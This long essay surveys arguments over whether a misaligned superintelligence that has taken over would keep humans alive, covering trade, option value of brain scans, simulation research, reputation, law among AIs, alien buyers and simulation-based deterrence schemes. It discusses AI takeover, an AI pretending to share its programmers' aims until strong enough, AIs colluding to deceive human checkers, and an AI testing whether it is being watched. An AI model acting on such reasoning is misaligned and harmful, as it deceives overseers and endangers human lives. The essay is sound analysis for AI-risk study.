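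The chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation depends on the game having no fixed end. If both sides knew when robots would make human workers useless to the AI, the AI would do best to attack at the last exchange. People who foresaw this would attack one exchange earlier, the AI would try to attack before they did, and so on back to the first exchange. Uncertainty about the date, like that reflected in the disagreement between Cotra and Lee, would make peace easier to keep.

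Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument depends on human labor keeping its value, and they specify more precisely than Thompson when it would. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than humans at every task this involves. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live and the AI can save its own for finding primes. If it is short of energy, it does better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

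Some people expect more capable AIs to be short of energy less often, since an AI might build fusion reactors. This may be too hopeful, because an AI that is short of chips can use land, energy and materials to build more chip factories. A shortage of chips could protect people for years, but over a longer period the AI would probably be limited by resources that people also use.

Salib and Goldstein accept that neither the losses from fighting nor the gains from trade would give an arbitrarily powerful AI a reason to cooperate with humans, though they think an AI would have to be very powerful for this to be true. Their proposal is therefore most useful with AIs that could still lose a war against humans, or at least suffer badly in one, and these are not yet powerful agents. A stronger AI might still respect human property as a signal to other AIs, but that reason doesn't depend on human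 labor.

### Something better from the same resources

Yudkowsky and Soares think human labour would have almost no value to a superintelligence. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. A human paired with a chess program plays better than the human alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of perspectives, it could design minds that differed from one another far more than humans do and used much less energy.

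In the chess example, the human partner makes the team worse even when the help is free. One commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares this to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's help may be worth less than the supervision, delay and wasted food it causes. But chess and diagnosis are purely mental tasks, so they don't show that a machine will soon be better than a person at crawling under a floor to fix a cable.

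People would probably remain useful longest for physical work. Lee suggests that the human hand might always be better at certain tasks because living tissue heals, and notes that engineers still can't build anything that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. But even if living tissue is the best material for some jobs, the AI could grow or breed something suited to them. A human is unlikely to be the best possible organism for maintaining servers, so an AI might gradually breed its workers into something else, as it might its pets.

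Yudkowsky and Soares are right about an AI for which M is greater than L. Such an AI would gain more by giving machines the resources people use than by leaving those resources with people, even after subtracting what it would take to supply the machines and remove the people. Thompson's argument, and that of Salib and Goldstein, can be right as long as L is greater. L could stay greater even after AIs stop depending on people in the way Cotra describes, since AIs that could survive without people might still gain by employing them. In *We don't trade with ants*, AI Impacts expects that people might have niche uses for a while, partly because AIs will be able to tell them what they want done.

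People could use this time to bargain for protection afterward. But when the AI had to keep its side of the bargain, they would have nothing left to offer and no way to punish it, so they would be protected only if it had some other reason to keep its word.

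## Studying or simulating weaker minds to gain information

An AI that would gain nothing by employing people might still learn something from them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the value of information in the usual way, as the value an agent can expect from the best decisions it can make with the information, minus the value it can expect from the best decisions it can make without it. The difference is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learns, but it is zero if the information would never change what the agent does.

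This measure leaves out the value that a curious agent places on knowledge for its own sake. For other agents, a fact about people is worth having only if some decision depends on it. An AI might keep people because it doesn't yet know whether it will face such a decision. It might need to know what particular people are about to do. Or it might study people to learn what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe are like, on the theory that creatures like us build them.

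### Keeping people in case they prove useful

Turchin (2021) argues in *Message to Any Future AI* that an AI that sees no use for people now may find one later. He addressed the message to AI, hoping that one would read it before deciding what to do with us. Sparing people has option value because the AI can still kill them later, when it knows more, but can't undo killing them. Turchin adds that working through all the possible reasons for sparing people might take more computation than sparing them and returning to the question once computation is plentiful.

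The option value depends on what else the AI could do. Let one unit be a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, which is at the top of the published estimates of the resources needed to keep a living Earth. Suppose the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of someday finding a use for people, and that this use would be worth 5,000 units. Storing scans of everyone takes a thousandth of a unit, and rebuilding humanity from the scans would take 100 units.

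| What the AI does | Units it gives up now | Units it can expect later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps people alive | 1 | 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5 | 4 |
| Kills them but stores scans | 0.001 | (5,000 − 100) ÷ 1,000 = 4.9 | 4.899 |
| Kills them and stores nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst option for the AI is to destroy people without recording them. Scanning people and then killing them is better for the AI than keeping them alive, because it would have to rebuild humanity in only one case out of 1,000, and rebuilding takes only a hundred times as many resources as keeping people alive.

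Living people come out ahead only if rebuilt people might be less useful. Let p be the chance that the AI finds a use for people and B what that use is worth. Let c be what the AI gives up to keep people alive, s what it gives up to store them, r what it gives up to rebuild them, and q the share of B that it could still get from rebuilt people. Keeping people alive is better than storing them if

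p[(1 − q)B + r] > c − s.

With the numbers above, this is true if q is below about 0.82. An AI that scanned people in a hurry with crude instruments might well lose a fifth of what made them useful, while one that waited for excellent scanners would lose almost nothing. Option value therefore protects living people best just after a takeover.

Turchin more or less accepts that a record of humans could replace living ones. If an AI has to kill humanity, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing or scanning people's brains, and as late as possible. He estimates that the information about humans would fit into a few milligrams of advanced computing material. A space station for a small group would have a mass of several thousand tons, and a station for everybody would need ten tons per person, or about 100 billion tons. Even that is less than a hundred-billionth of the easily available solid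 matter in the inner solar system. But a small group would be enough to breed more humans, and the scans would be enough to restore individuals, so an AI could keep most of its options open without keeping eight billion people alive.

He also recommends keeping the whole Earth because nobody knows which information will turn out to be critical, although he admits that this option requires the most resources. The same reason applies to every beetle and every sand dune. An AI that followed it consistently could hardly build anything, so it would need a reason to think that people are more likely to be useful than whatever it would make from the same matter.

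Option value also tends to run out as the AI learns whether people are useful. In 999 cases out of 1,000, p will shrink toward zero. In the remaining case, people will turn out to be useful, which will protect them more firmly than option value did. The AI still can't expect p to fall on average, because if it did, its estimate should already be lower. In the example, keeping people alive stops being worthwhile once p drops below one in 5,000, while storing scans stays worthwhile until p drops below about one in five million.

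Turchin advises the AI to put off anything irreversible until it has finished improving itself or has explored the whole universe, whichever comes first. Exploring the universe would take billions of years, but an AI might finish improving itself within a few years of taking over. After that, the advice would no longer rule out irreversible actions.

### Predicting particular people

Bostrom describes an AI that simulates human minds, perhaps trillions of them, to improve its understanding of human psychology and sociology. It might place them in simulated surroundings, expose them to various stimuli and study their reactions. Once they were no longer informative, it might destroy them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. If the simulations were conscious, this could be a moral catastrophe, which Bostrom calls mind crime. He adds that an AI might pressure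 agents outside the simulation by threatening to mistreat simulated people or promising to reward them.

Predictions about people are most useful to an AI while people can still stop it. Bostrom mentions an AI that works out what its programmers meant by its goal so that it can pretend to share their intentions until it is strong enough to stop pretending. While it is pretending, a wrong guess about a single engineer could get it switched off. Once it has secure control, it has much less reason to care what the engineer will do.

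The need to predict people is also a poor reason for keeping them, because the AI could remove that need by killing them. If the AI already has some other reason to keep people, good predictions help them a little by making them easier to guard.

Bostrom leaves open how accurately an AI could predict a human-like being without simulating its brain in enough detail to make the simulation conscious. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) discusses large simulations, which model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds and some of the thinking in each. Crude versions are already feasible, and researchers have run a smaller simulation in which ChatGPT controlled 25 characters. Saad thinks it more than 90 percent likely that people or AIs will run at least thousands of large simulations within a century, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technical progress. Saad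 gives only about a 60 percent chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible in that time. Even if conscious simulated minds came to outnumber humans, Saad would expect most large simulations to contain none. So an AI could do a great deal of research on human behavior without living people or conscious copies of them.

### Sampling other superintelligences

An AI might also be interested in people as an example of a species that builds superintelligences. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes an AI's models of the humans around it from its models of alien civilizations, because the AI could have reason to make either in great detail. Turchin suggests in his message that an AI would want to simulate the human past to help solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large, old universe. It could then estimate what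 kinds of alien AI it might meet. He warns that this would be harder if the AI had killed humanity early on.

*Our Reality* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) uses this motive to argue that we probably live in a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal. In the theory, this AI is expanding through space and wants to know what rivals it will meet, so it simulates many evolved species to see what superintelligences they create. The essay ends with a list of ways the theory could be false, several of which count against the motive itself.

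Miller and Turchin assume that humans will probably build a paperclip maximizer and that we are a fairly typical technological species, so such AIs are common. They admit that we might not build one, but the motive doesn't depend on this. As one commenter pointed out, a superintelligence that shared its makers' values could also expand through space, and it would have the same reason to learn about other AIs.

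The next assumption is that the AI expects to meet rivals and would benefit from knowing what they want. This knowledge could help it decide how much of its resources to put into weapons. Two AIs that had each worked out the other's values might avoid a destructive war, or even start trading before they met. However, if intelligent life is very rare and the universe is expanding, the AI may calculate that it will almost certainly never meet a rival. The information would then be of almost no use, unless so much is at stake that even a tiny chance of a meeting justifies some research.

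Miller and Turchin argue that if an AI wants to know about superintelligences, it makes sense to simulate a sample of evolved species and see what they build. Their reason is that there are far fewer kinds of mind that could evolve than possible kinds of superintelligence. They concede that the AI might be able to estimate the results without simulations, or that all superintelligences might converge on the same game theory and find each other predictable anyway.

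They also think the AI would end each simulation before the new superintelligence got going, because a simulated superintelligence would use a lot of computing power and might find a way to harm the real world. The simulation would therefore leave out what the AI wants to learn about. A commenter on *Our Reality* compared this to studying human psychology by examining the single-celled organisms that will someday evolve into humans. The commenter thought an AI preparing for an unknown opponent would do better to build weapons and study advanced game theory.

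Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. If he is right, an AI's values may be settled soon after it is built, and simulating its makers might reveal a good deal about those values. The simulation would reveal much less about the AI's strategy or technology a million years later.

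The simulations also have to use resources sparingly. Miller and Turchin assume that the AI has the resources of thousands of galaxies but wants to save most of them for its main goal. It would therefore fake most of the cosmos and most of human history, and many apparent people would not be conscious. One commenter thought the AI could leave out far more if it only wants to know roughly what kind of AI humans would build, just as engineers don't simulate a car molecule by molecule. Someone replied that our own world may not be simulated in molecular detail either, and a commenter answered that even individual conscious people might be more detail than the AI needs.

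Another commenter would simulate the brains in detail and simplify everything else, and guessed that a trillion operations per second, or perhaps a hundred times that, might capture a brain's decisions well enough. Current AI chips perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on roughly a kilowatt. At the higher figure, eight billion simulated brains would need 800 gigawatts, about as much power as eight billion human bodies use. If the AI simulated in detail only the 10,000 people with the most influence over AI, it would need one megawatt.

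An AI could save more computation by choosing carefully what to rerun. One commenter explained this with poker. You could test a strategy by playing 100 million random hands. Or you could deal 100,000 starting positions, play each 100 times, and then play the 10,000 most unpredictable ones another 1,000 times each. That takes 20 million hands, and half of them go to the positions where the result is most in doubt. Similarly, an AI could rerun the close elections and near accidents in a species' last few decades without repeating its whole history.

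Miller and Turchin conclude that these simulations contain more conscious observers like us than anything else does, so we are probably in one. They list several reasons for doubt: efficient simulations might contain no conscious observers, someone might run a huge number of simulations for other purposes, and in an infinite universe there may be no sensible way to count. These doubts are about whether we are in a simulation. An AI might well want the information regardless, and get it from models in which nobody is conscious.

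Even the conscious inhabitants of such a simulation would be safe only until the simulator got its result. Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or restart once humans either lose control to a superintelligence or ensure they never build one. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, they ask the supposed simulator to spare us. One commenter on the original essay had suggested pausing AI development, since the simulator would then have to wait.

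Living humans would be even less useful for this research than simulated ones. An AI that has taken over on Earth is itself the superintelligence humanity built, so it already knows the outcome of this one example. People under its guard can't show it again how a species behaves when nothing more powerful is in control.

### The limits of simulation

An AI could replace living people with simulations only if the simulations were good enough. Tom Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that humans are too complex for any AI to simulate perfectly, and that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would therefore keep us.

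Dekan appeals first to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. A very short program can print the same digit a million times, but the shortest program that prints a million random digits is usually about as long as the digits themselves. If a human life is more like the random digits, nothing much shorter than a complete record could reproduce it exactly. An AI with enough storage could still make that record and keep it after the person was dead.

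He also suggests that human society is computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to predict what it will do is to work through every step. A simulation does this too, and a fast enough computer might get through the steps sooner than living people do.

Chaos is a more serious obstacle. Dekan cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about colliding billiard balls. To predict the ninth collision, you have to account for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and by the 56th you have to account for every particle in the universe. If society is anything like this, no AI could predict exactly what a particular country will be like in fifty years. It could preserve the country and watch, but it would see only one of many possible histories. An AI that wants to know what kinds of superintelligence evolved species tend to build needs the whole range of histories,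 and simulations can provide it even if none matches the real one. Similarly, meteorologists can say roughly how many wet days Paris will have next year, even though weather is chaotic.

Dekan accepts that a rough model would be enough for routine purposes, but he worries about small inventions or cultural shifts that make its predictions wrong, and about rare events that statistics don't capture. Foreseeing these surprises could be very important to an AI that people can still harm. But by Bostrom's measure, foreseeing most of them would be worth nothing to an AI in secure control, because it would do the same thing either way.

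A commenter objected that, by Dekan's reasoning, an AI that wanted to know as much as possible would have to turn our atoms into computers to calculate more digits of pi, since computing them is the only way to know them. Dekan replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things, such as humanity. Perhaps some would, but that depends on what they are curious about and doesn't follow from the difficulty of simulating people.

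The best remaining reason for an AI to keep living people is to check its simulations against them. Another commenter on Dekan's essay agreed that the AI would need some real humans for calibration, but expected it not to need them afterward. Dekan doubted that the calibration could ever succeed. Even if he is right and the checking never ends, the AI wouldn't need everyone. The accuracy of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 10,000 people chosen at random, the AI could estimate almost any percentage to within about one point, whether they came from one city or the whole species. At Turchin's ten tons per person, their space station would have about a millionth of the mass of a station for everybody. The sample would miss most rare individuals, though scans could cover many of them. It also couldn't show how whole nations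 behave, and for that the AI might want millions of people.

A living Earth would take so few resources that the information gained from it could still conceivably justify keeping it. Suppose the AI expects to lose a tenth of its resources in conflicts with rivals. If studying living people reduced that loss by one part in 100 million, the AI would save a billionth of its resources, which is about the most that a living Earth is likely to take. But the AI would already have the scans, the simulations and the 10,000 people, so the rest of humanity would have to add enough information to be worth that billionth.

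An AI that wanted to see how people behave when left to themselves would have to let them live roughly normal lives. A commenter on Dekan's essay imagined thousands of real planets where real humans live under a sky that is fake beyond a certain distance, as in the film *The Truman Show*. Large numbers of humans would then survive, but probably not the people alive at the takeover. Anyone who remembered the takeover would spoil the experiment, so the AI would have good reason to start with newly made humans who had never heard of it.

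## Concern for what other powerful agents will think or pay

An AI that expects to meet other powerful agents might study people to predict those agents. It might also spare people because the other agents would judge it by how it treated its makers, or would pay to have them. These agents could be rival AIs on Earth, AIs that the first AI builds later, or alien civilizations with their own superintelligences.

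### Reputation

In 2023 James Miller, who later wrote *Our Reality* with Turchin, published an open letter with three colleagues asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and kept most of its arguments, several of which concern reputation. An agent that destroys a weaker one for a small gain shows others how it may treat them if it becomes stronger than they are. Rival AIs might then refuse to trade with it. Aliens might arm themselves instead of negotiating, especially if they also evolved, or if they feel some kinship with us because life on their planet shares a distant origin with life on Earth.

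Even a small chance of meeting aliens could give the AI reason to spare people. Suppose it thinks it has a 10% chance of ever meeting them and expects their cooperation to be worth 1% of its resources. If keeping Earth alive takes a billionth of its resources, sparing people is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance that the aliens cooperate if they meet by more than one in a million.

If sparing people takes few resources, it is weak evidence of good character, because an untrustworthy AI can easily do it too. Suppose half of all superintelligences are trustworthy, and that 90 percent of the trustworthy ones and 80 percent of the untrustworthy ones spare their makers. An alien that finds the makers alive should raise its estimate that the AI is trustworthy from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If it learns that the AI killed them, it should lower the estimate to 33 percent. The AI would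 therefore spare people mainly to avoid suspicion, and that motive would protect them just as well. But if almost all superintelligences kill their makers, doing so is only weak evidence that a particular AI is untrustworthy.

The aliens would also have to be able to find out what had happened, or the AI's concern for its reputation would not protect the original humans. Chakrabarti suggests that they may be watching Earth or may have received our radio signals, and so could tell surviving humans from humans the AI had recreated. The AI could never catch up with signals that have already left, but a broadcast from 1936 has traveled only 90 light-years, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across, and is extremely faint by now. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026), civilizations that meet at a border might find it hard to verify commitments about what happens deep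 inside each other's territory. Earth could be a billion light-years from the border. An AI that had killed everyone could show its visitors forged records and a few newly made humans.

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could cooperate without relying on reputation, because they could examine one another's code. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for MIRI last revised in 2025, he imagines one AI that designs tiny machines for humans and another that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the designs through. The checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, so the two can cheat the humans without having dealt with each other before. Humans can't join such bargains because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In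 a world with 20 superintelligences and humanity, Yudkowsky expects the superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humans.

The reputation argument is seriously weakened if powerful agents can read each other's code. An AI might follow a rule of dealing honestly with any agent that can verify its intentions and taking whatever it likes from everyone else. A strong partner that read this rule would know that it was safe, however the AI had treated humans. The partner might still hesitate, because a distant AI could send a false copy of its code, and because the partner might someday be too weak to check.

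### Law among AIs

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues that people should worry less about what future robots value than about whether they keep the law. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and neighbors who won't rob them, and don't much care what those neighbors value. If robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income". In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings now and secure property rights in the future could allow many of our descendants to survive among much richer neighbors.

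*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why robots might respect human property even without sympathy for people. Law works because a very large group commits to siding with anyone who is attacked, so anyone who robs a weak neighbor has to face the whole group. To rob a minority safely, the robbers must win over most of the group's power before anyone reports them. If they succeed, they will be left in a smaller group that has just shown it can rob a minority unpunished. The next robbery will then be easier to organize, and many who joined the first may be its victims.

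This protects people better when they own a smaller share of all property. If humans own a tenth, dividing it up makes everyone else 11 percent richer, which may be worth some risk. If they own only a billionth, taking it isn't worthwhile for an AI if joining in raises its own chance of being robbed of everything by more than about one in a billion. Law would therefore protect people best once the AIs' economy had grown far larger than the human one, provided people had kept their property until then.

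Law offers no protection against an AI more powerful than everyone else combined, since such an AI needs no allies. Even if power is spread widely, AIs might agree to exclude humans from the law's protection. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes such a boundary as a Schelling point, a choice that people or machines can settle on without discussion because each expects the others to make it. If the line between humans and AIs is obvious and there is no similar line among the AIs, they can rob humans without much fear of being robbed next. A wide range of robots and human-machine combinations would make the line less obvious, as would trade and friendship across it, while separate laws for humans and AIs would make it more obvious. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations have might help, because humans and AIs would depend on the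 same courts.

Colonial history is some reason for pessimism. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* noted that constant fighting among colonial powers did not save the people they colonized. European states also kept enforcing property rights at home while they took land overseas. The line between colonizer and colonized was clear enough that a landowner in England had little reason to see a seizure in Africa as a threat to his own estate. AIs would probably find the line between themselves and humans at least as clear. If the law did hold for humans, though, they would keep their homes and could manage their own affairs, which is much more than a shelter would give them.

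### The fear of being surpassed

Because nothing travels faster than light, a powerful AI can't closely control the AIs it sends to distant stars, and these may develop different goals and grow more powerful than their maker. Chakrabarti suggests that by sparing humanity, the AI would help establish a norm that agents don't eliminate their creators. He concedes in a footnote that human norms developed among creatures with short lives and similar minds who lived close together, and that they probably won't apply to AIs without significant changes.

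Even if the norm did apply, it would be poor insurance for an AI that wants as many resources as possible. Suppose the norm guarantees the weak only enough to survive. The AI gives up a billionth of its resources for humans now and, if something surpasses it, keeps perhaps a billionth itself. At best it breaks even, and only if it is certain both that it will be surpassed and that sparing humans will make its successor spare it. An AI that cared a great deal about continuing to exist and very little about how much it owned might still find this worthwhile. A norm that let the weak keep all their property would be worth more to a greedy AI, but the AI would first have to leave humans all of theirs.

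It is also unclear why a successor would care about the precedent. A successor with a similar mind might treat its maker as its maker had treated humans, but one with different goals would do whatever served those goals. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes that older generations pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve specific loyalties. Payment gives a successor a reason to look after its maker, whatever the successor's goals. But this requires a law that both generations respect, and it helps humans only if they can pay too.

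### Norms among civilizations

If there are many powerful civilizations, they may already have rules about how to treat weaker ones. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host could consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. Its members might share norms because advanced societies tend to end up with similar values, or because they negotiate with their neighbors as countries do. Members too far apart to communicate might also coordinate by predicting one another's choices.

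Bostrom compares humanity to a guest in someone else's house, who has both prudent and moral reasons to follow the house rules. He concludes that we should build a superintelligence that will be a good cosmic citizen. An AI indifferent to morality could still see the prudent reasons. If those rules protected weak species, even a misaligned AI might spare us to stay on good terms with the host.

Bostrom doesn't argue that the norms would protect weak species, and some of the possibilities he lists suggest they wouldn't. The host might give each civilization one vote, so humanity could count for as much as a galactic empire. It might instead give one vote per joule of available energy. At its present energy use, humanity would then have only a few votes for every 100 trillion held by a civilization that captured the entire output of a star like the Sun. If most members of the host are misaligned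 AIs that happen to share a goal, Bostrom thinks they may prefer that we build another like them. They would be unlikely to punish that AI for how it treated its makers, since they had probably treated their own makers the same way.

He does give one reason to think the host would favor more easily satisfied AIs. Most humans would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 percent chance of a hundred, and an agent with that preference has less reason to fight its neighbors for more. Such an AI might also find it easier to leave Earth alone, but it would do so because of its own goals, whether or not a host existed.

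*What can we say about the cosmic host?* describes Bostrom's argument as a ladder of assumptions, each resting on the ones below. It assumes that advanced civilizations are rational in some sense, can coordinate over huge distances, and care about what happens far away. It also assumes that their preferences give others a reason to comply, and that a superintelligence can work out what those preferences are. A rule that holds only because a much stronger party can impose it with negligible effort is domination rather than a norm. Many civilizations might not want to impose rules on anyone. They might be hiding from one another, watching without interfering, or waiting billions of years for the universe to cool so that they can compute more efficiently.

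The AI might also never meet any of them. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains another civilization. Hanson, however, predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that each rapidly expanding civilization will eventually hear about and even meet thousands of others.

Even if Hanson is right, the meetings could be far off. If the nearest such civilization started a billion light-years away and both sides expanded at almost the speed of light, they would meet in roughly 500 million years. An AI that discounted the future by only a millionth of a percent a year would value a benefit received then at less than 1 percent of the same benefit today.

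### Selling people to aliens

An AI could also profit from people by selling records of them, even if it didn't care what anyone thought of it. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call such a sale the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after a superintelligence takes over. The AI keeps records of humans while its probes spread out to harvest the stars. Far from Earth, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence, and some of the aliens buy a copy of the records. These aliens then run digital humans for their own purposes, in what amounts to a zoo, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider a happy ending.

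The story is plausible largely because storing records takes so few resources. If scans of everyone fit into a few milligrams of material, as Turchin estimates, an AI with the equipment to make them could justify storing them even if it thought a sale very unlikely. Keeping people alive until the sale is harder to justify. With a one in ten chance of finding a buyer, the AI would need to expect the buyer to pay over a hundred-millionth of the AI's resources more for a living Earth than for the scans.

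Most buyers would have no reason to pay extra for people who had never died. The AI could send scans by radio and sell the same set to a thousand civilizations, and a historian or a zookeeper could revive as many people as it wanted. Compassionate aliens might pay more for people who had never died, because paying just as well for scans would make it more profitable for an AI to kill and scan its makers than to let them live. But they would face the same problem of checking from a great distance what had happened on Earth half a billion years earlier.

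Nobody knows how common such buyers would be. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research list payment from aliens as one reason an AI might keep humans alive. He admits that nearly everyone might have better uses for their resources, but thinks it could be enough if a tiny fraction of powerful beings each spent a non-trivial share. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would want humans in a zoo if the AI didn't. The suggested answer was that there are more aliens, so some might care even if the average one doesn't.

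Researchers have made little progress on whether aliens would be compassionate at all, according to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. Civilizations that expand through space may tend to develop similar goals. But humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals, and our morality may depend on accidents of our brains and cultures.

General compassion might not be enough either. Aliens who simply wanted more happy minds could create them with the resources they would have paid the AI, and could design them to be easier to please than we are. They would pay for humans only if they cared about these particular people, or about rescuing those whom other AIs had killed or captured. Even then, thousands of other lost species might have an equal claim to their help.

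Buyers who care about humans also make humans useful as hostages. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might threaten to harm people to influence someone else, or carry out such a threat for another agent that paid it. He thinks such harm would probably be worse for the victims than death. An AI that holds only scans of people could make the same threat, because it could run the scans at any time and harm the simulated people.

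## The possibility that the powerful agent is itself being simulated

The buyers and judges considered so far live in the same universe as the AI and would have to meet it. But the AI might itself be in a simulated world whose makers are watching how it treats the people there. An AI that took this possibility seriously could have reason to treat people well even if they had nothing to offer it and it never expected to meet an alien.

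### A virtuous circle and a promise

*Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) briefly considers how the possibility of being simulated could affect behavior across a hierarchy of simulations. The paper is mainly about ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of a civilization's own past, including the minds of the people in it. A simulated civilization might run simulations of its own, and so might the people in those. Everyone except the unsimulated civilization at the bottom would have simulators who could reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards. Since nobody could be sure of being at the bottom, even the civilization that was there might have a reason to behave ethically. That would give everyone else more reason to behave ethically, and so on, in what Bostrom calls a "truly virtuous circle".

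The circle doesn't determine which conduct the simulators reward. If everyone expected a reward for obedience, or for being entertaining, the same reasoning would encourage those habits instead. Bostrom points out that the bottom civilization might also end a simulation when the people in it were about to become advanced enough to run their own, because its computers have to do the computing for every level.

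In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that people could use this kind of doubt to deter a hostile AI. He imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a hostile AI that will turn Earth into a computer to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. Nelson proposed promising now that, in the first future, people would have the friendly AI recreate the hostile one, with the same beliefs and observations, and run it until it was about to destroy humanity. If it went ahead, they would switch it off before it finished calculating. If it relented, they would let it finish. The hostile AI in the second future would have read this promise on the internet and wouldn't be able to tell whether it was the original or the copy.

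Suppose this AI has a 99 percent chance of finishing the calculation if it seizes Earth and a 98 percent chance if it leaves people alone. But seizing Earth works only if the AI isn't a copy, so it does better by sparing people once it thinks the chance of being a copy is above about 1 percent.

Nelson expected the plan to fail but thought it worth trying. One problem in his list *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) is that humans never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and other powerful minds may not either. He had earlier noticed that in 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga discussed a human version of the plan, in which someone threatens a villain, Dr. Evil, who can't tell whether he is the original or a duplicate. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga would not give in himself.

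The plan also works only on an AI that can get what it wants inside a simulation. An AI that wants to finish a calculation can do that in a simulated world as well as in the real one. But an AI that wants real paperclips loses nothing when someone switches off a simulation, because simulated paperclips never counted toward its goal.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this sort of influence anthropic capture. An AI is captured if it thinks it may be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways that its simulators will reward. In his message to future AIs, Turchin builds on Nelson's idea and tells them that they are probably in a test of their benevolence that has an unknown number of levels. An AI that seemed to have escaped might only have reached the next level.

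### Matolcsi's proposal

David Matolcsi developed the idea in 2024 into an offer that even a paperclip maximizer might accept. Suppose humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and then settle a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that they spend a small fraction of their resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. Each simulation has to be good enough to fool an AI that is barely able to take over its world and hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. If computers can't do this, the humans could let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky and watch it with tiny robots.

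Some of the AIs in these simulations will be misaligned and take over. To earn a reward, such an AI has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It then has to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out. If the simulators find that this change will last, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe, which it may use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that harms people, or that tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten itself, gets at most a server to run on.

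The AI has to commit itself early because a misaligned AI that really has taken over Earth will eventually be almost sure that it isn't in a simulation. As it spreads to other stars, it will find it harder to believe that anyone would simulate such a large world. With no hope of a reward, it would then take Earth too, unless it had already made itself unable to. An AI that waited for this evidence before deciding would behave well only in simulations, much as some carmakers' engine software reduced emissions only when it detected a test. Simulators who wanted to protect real people would have no reason to reward that behavior.

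Soares thinks an AI could tell when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation. The AI could try a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring an enormous number, and see whether its world had the resources to solve it. This is why Matolcsi forbids testing before the AI has committed itself. A simulator could also interfere to avoid detection. Bostrom imagines one editing the brain of anyone who notices an error, or going back a few seconds and running the scene again. Matolcsi considers tampering with the AI's thoughts in a similar way but isn't sure it would be ethical.

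The simulations themselves would take few resources. Bostrom estimates that simulating all the thinking in human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, while a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² per second. Simulating the AI's chips would take more computation, but a billion of today's best chips would perform about 10²⁴ operations per second, roughly what eight billion brains need on the lowest estimate he cites. Nearly all the resources the humans used would therefore go to rewards.

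They might still object to creating people who suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to fill the simulations with actors or with imitations that have no consciousness. If that proved impossible, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had lived. The AI itself can't be an unconscious imitation, because if simulated AIs were never conscious, a conscious AI would know that its world was real.

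### How much doubt is enough

Let p be the chance that the AI is in one of these simulations, and suppose the only other possibility is that its world is real. By sparing humans it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. If it cares about every planet equally, it should spare them when

10p > 1 − p,

or when p is above 1/11, about 9 percent. More generally, an AI that gives up c in the real world and would receive r from simulators should spare people when p is above c/(c + r).

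| What the AI gives up if its world is real | What it receives if its world is simulated | Chance of a rewarding simulation above which it spares people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planet | 2 planets | 1 in 3 |
| 1 planet | 10 planets | 1 in 11 |
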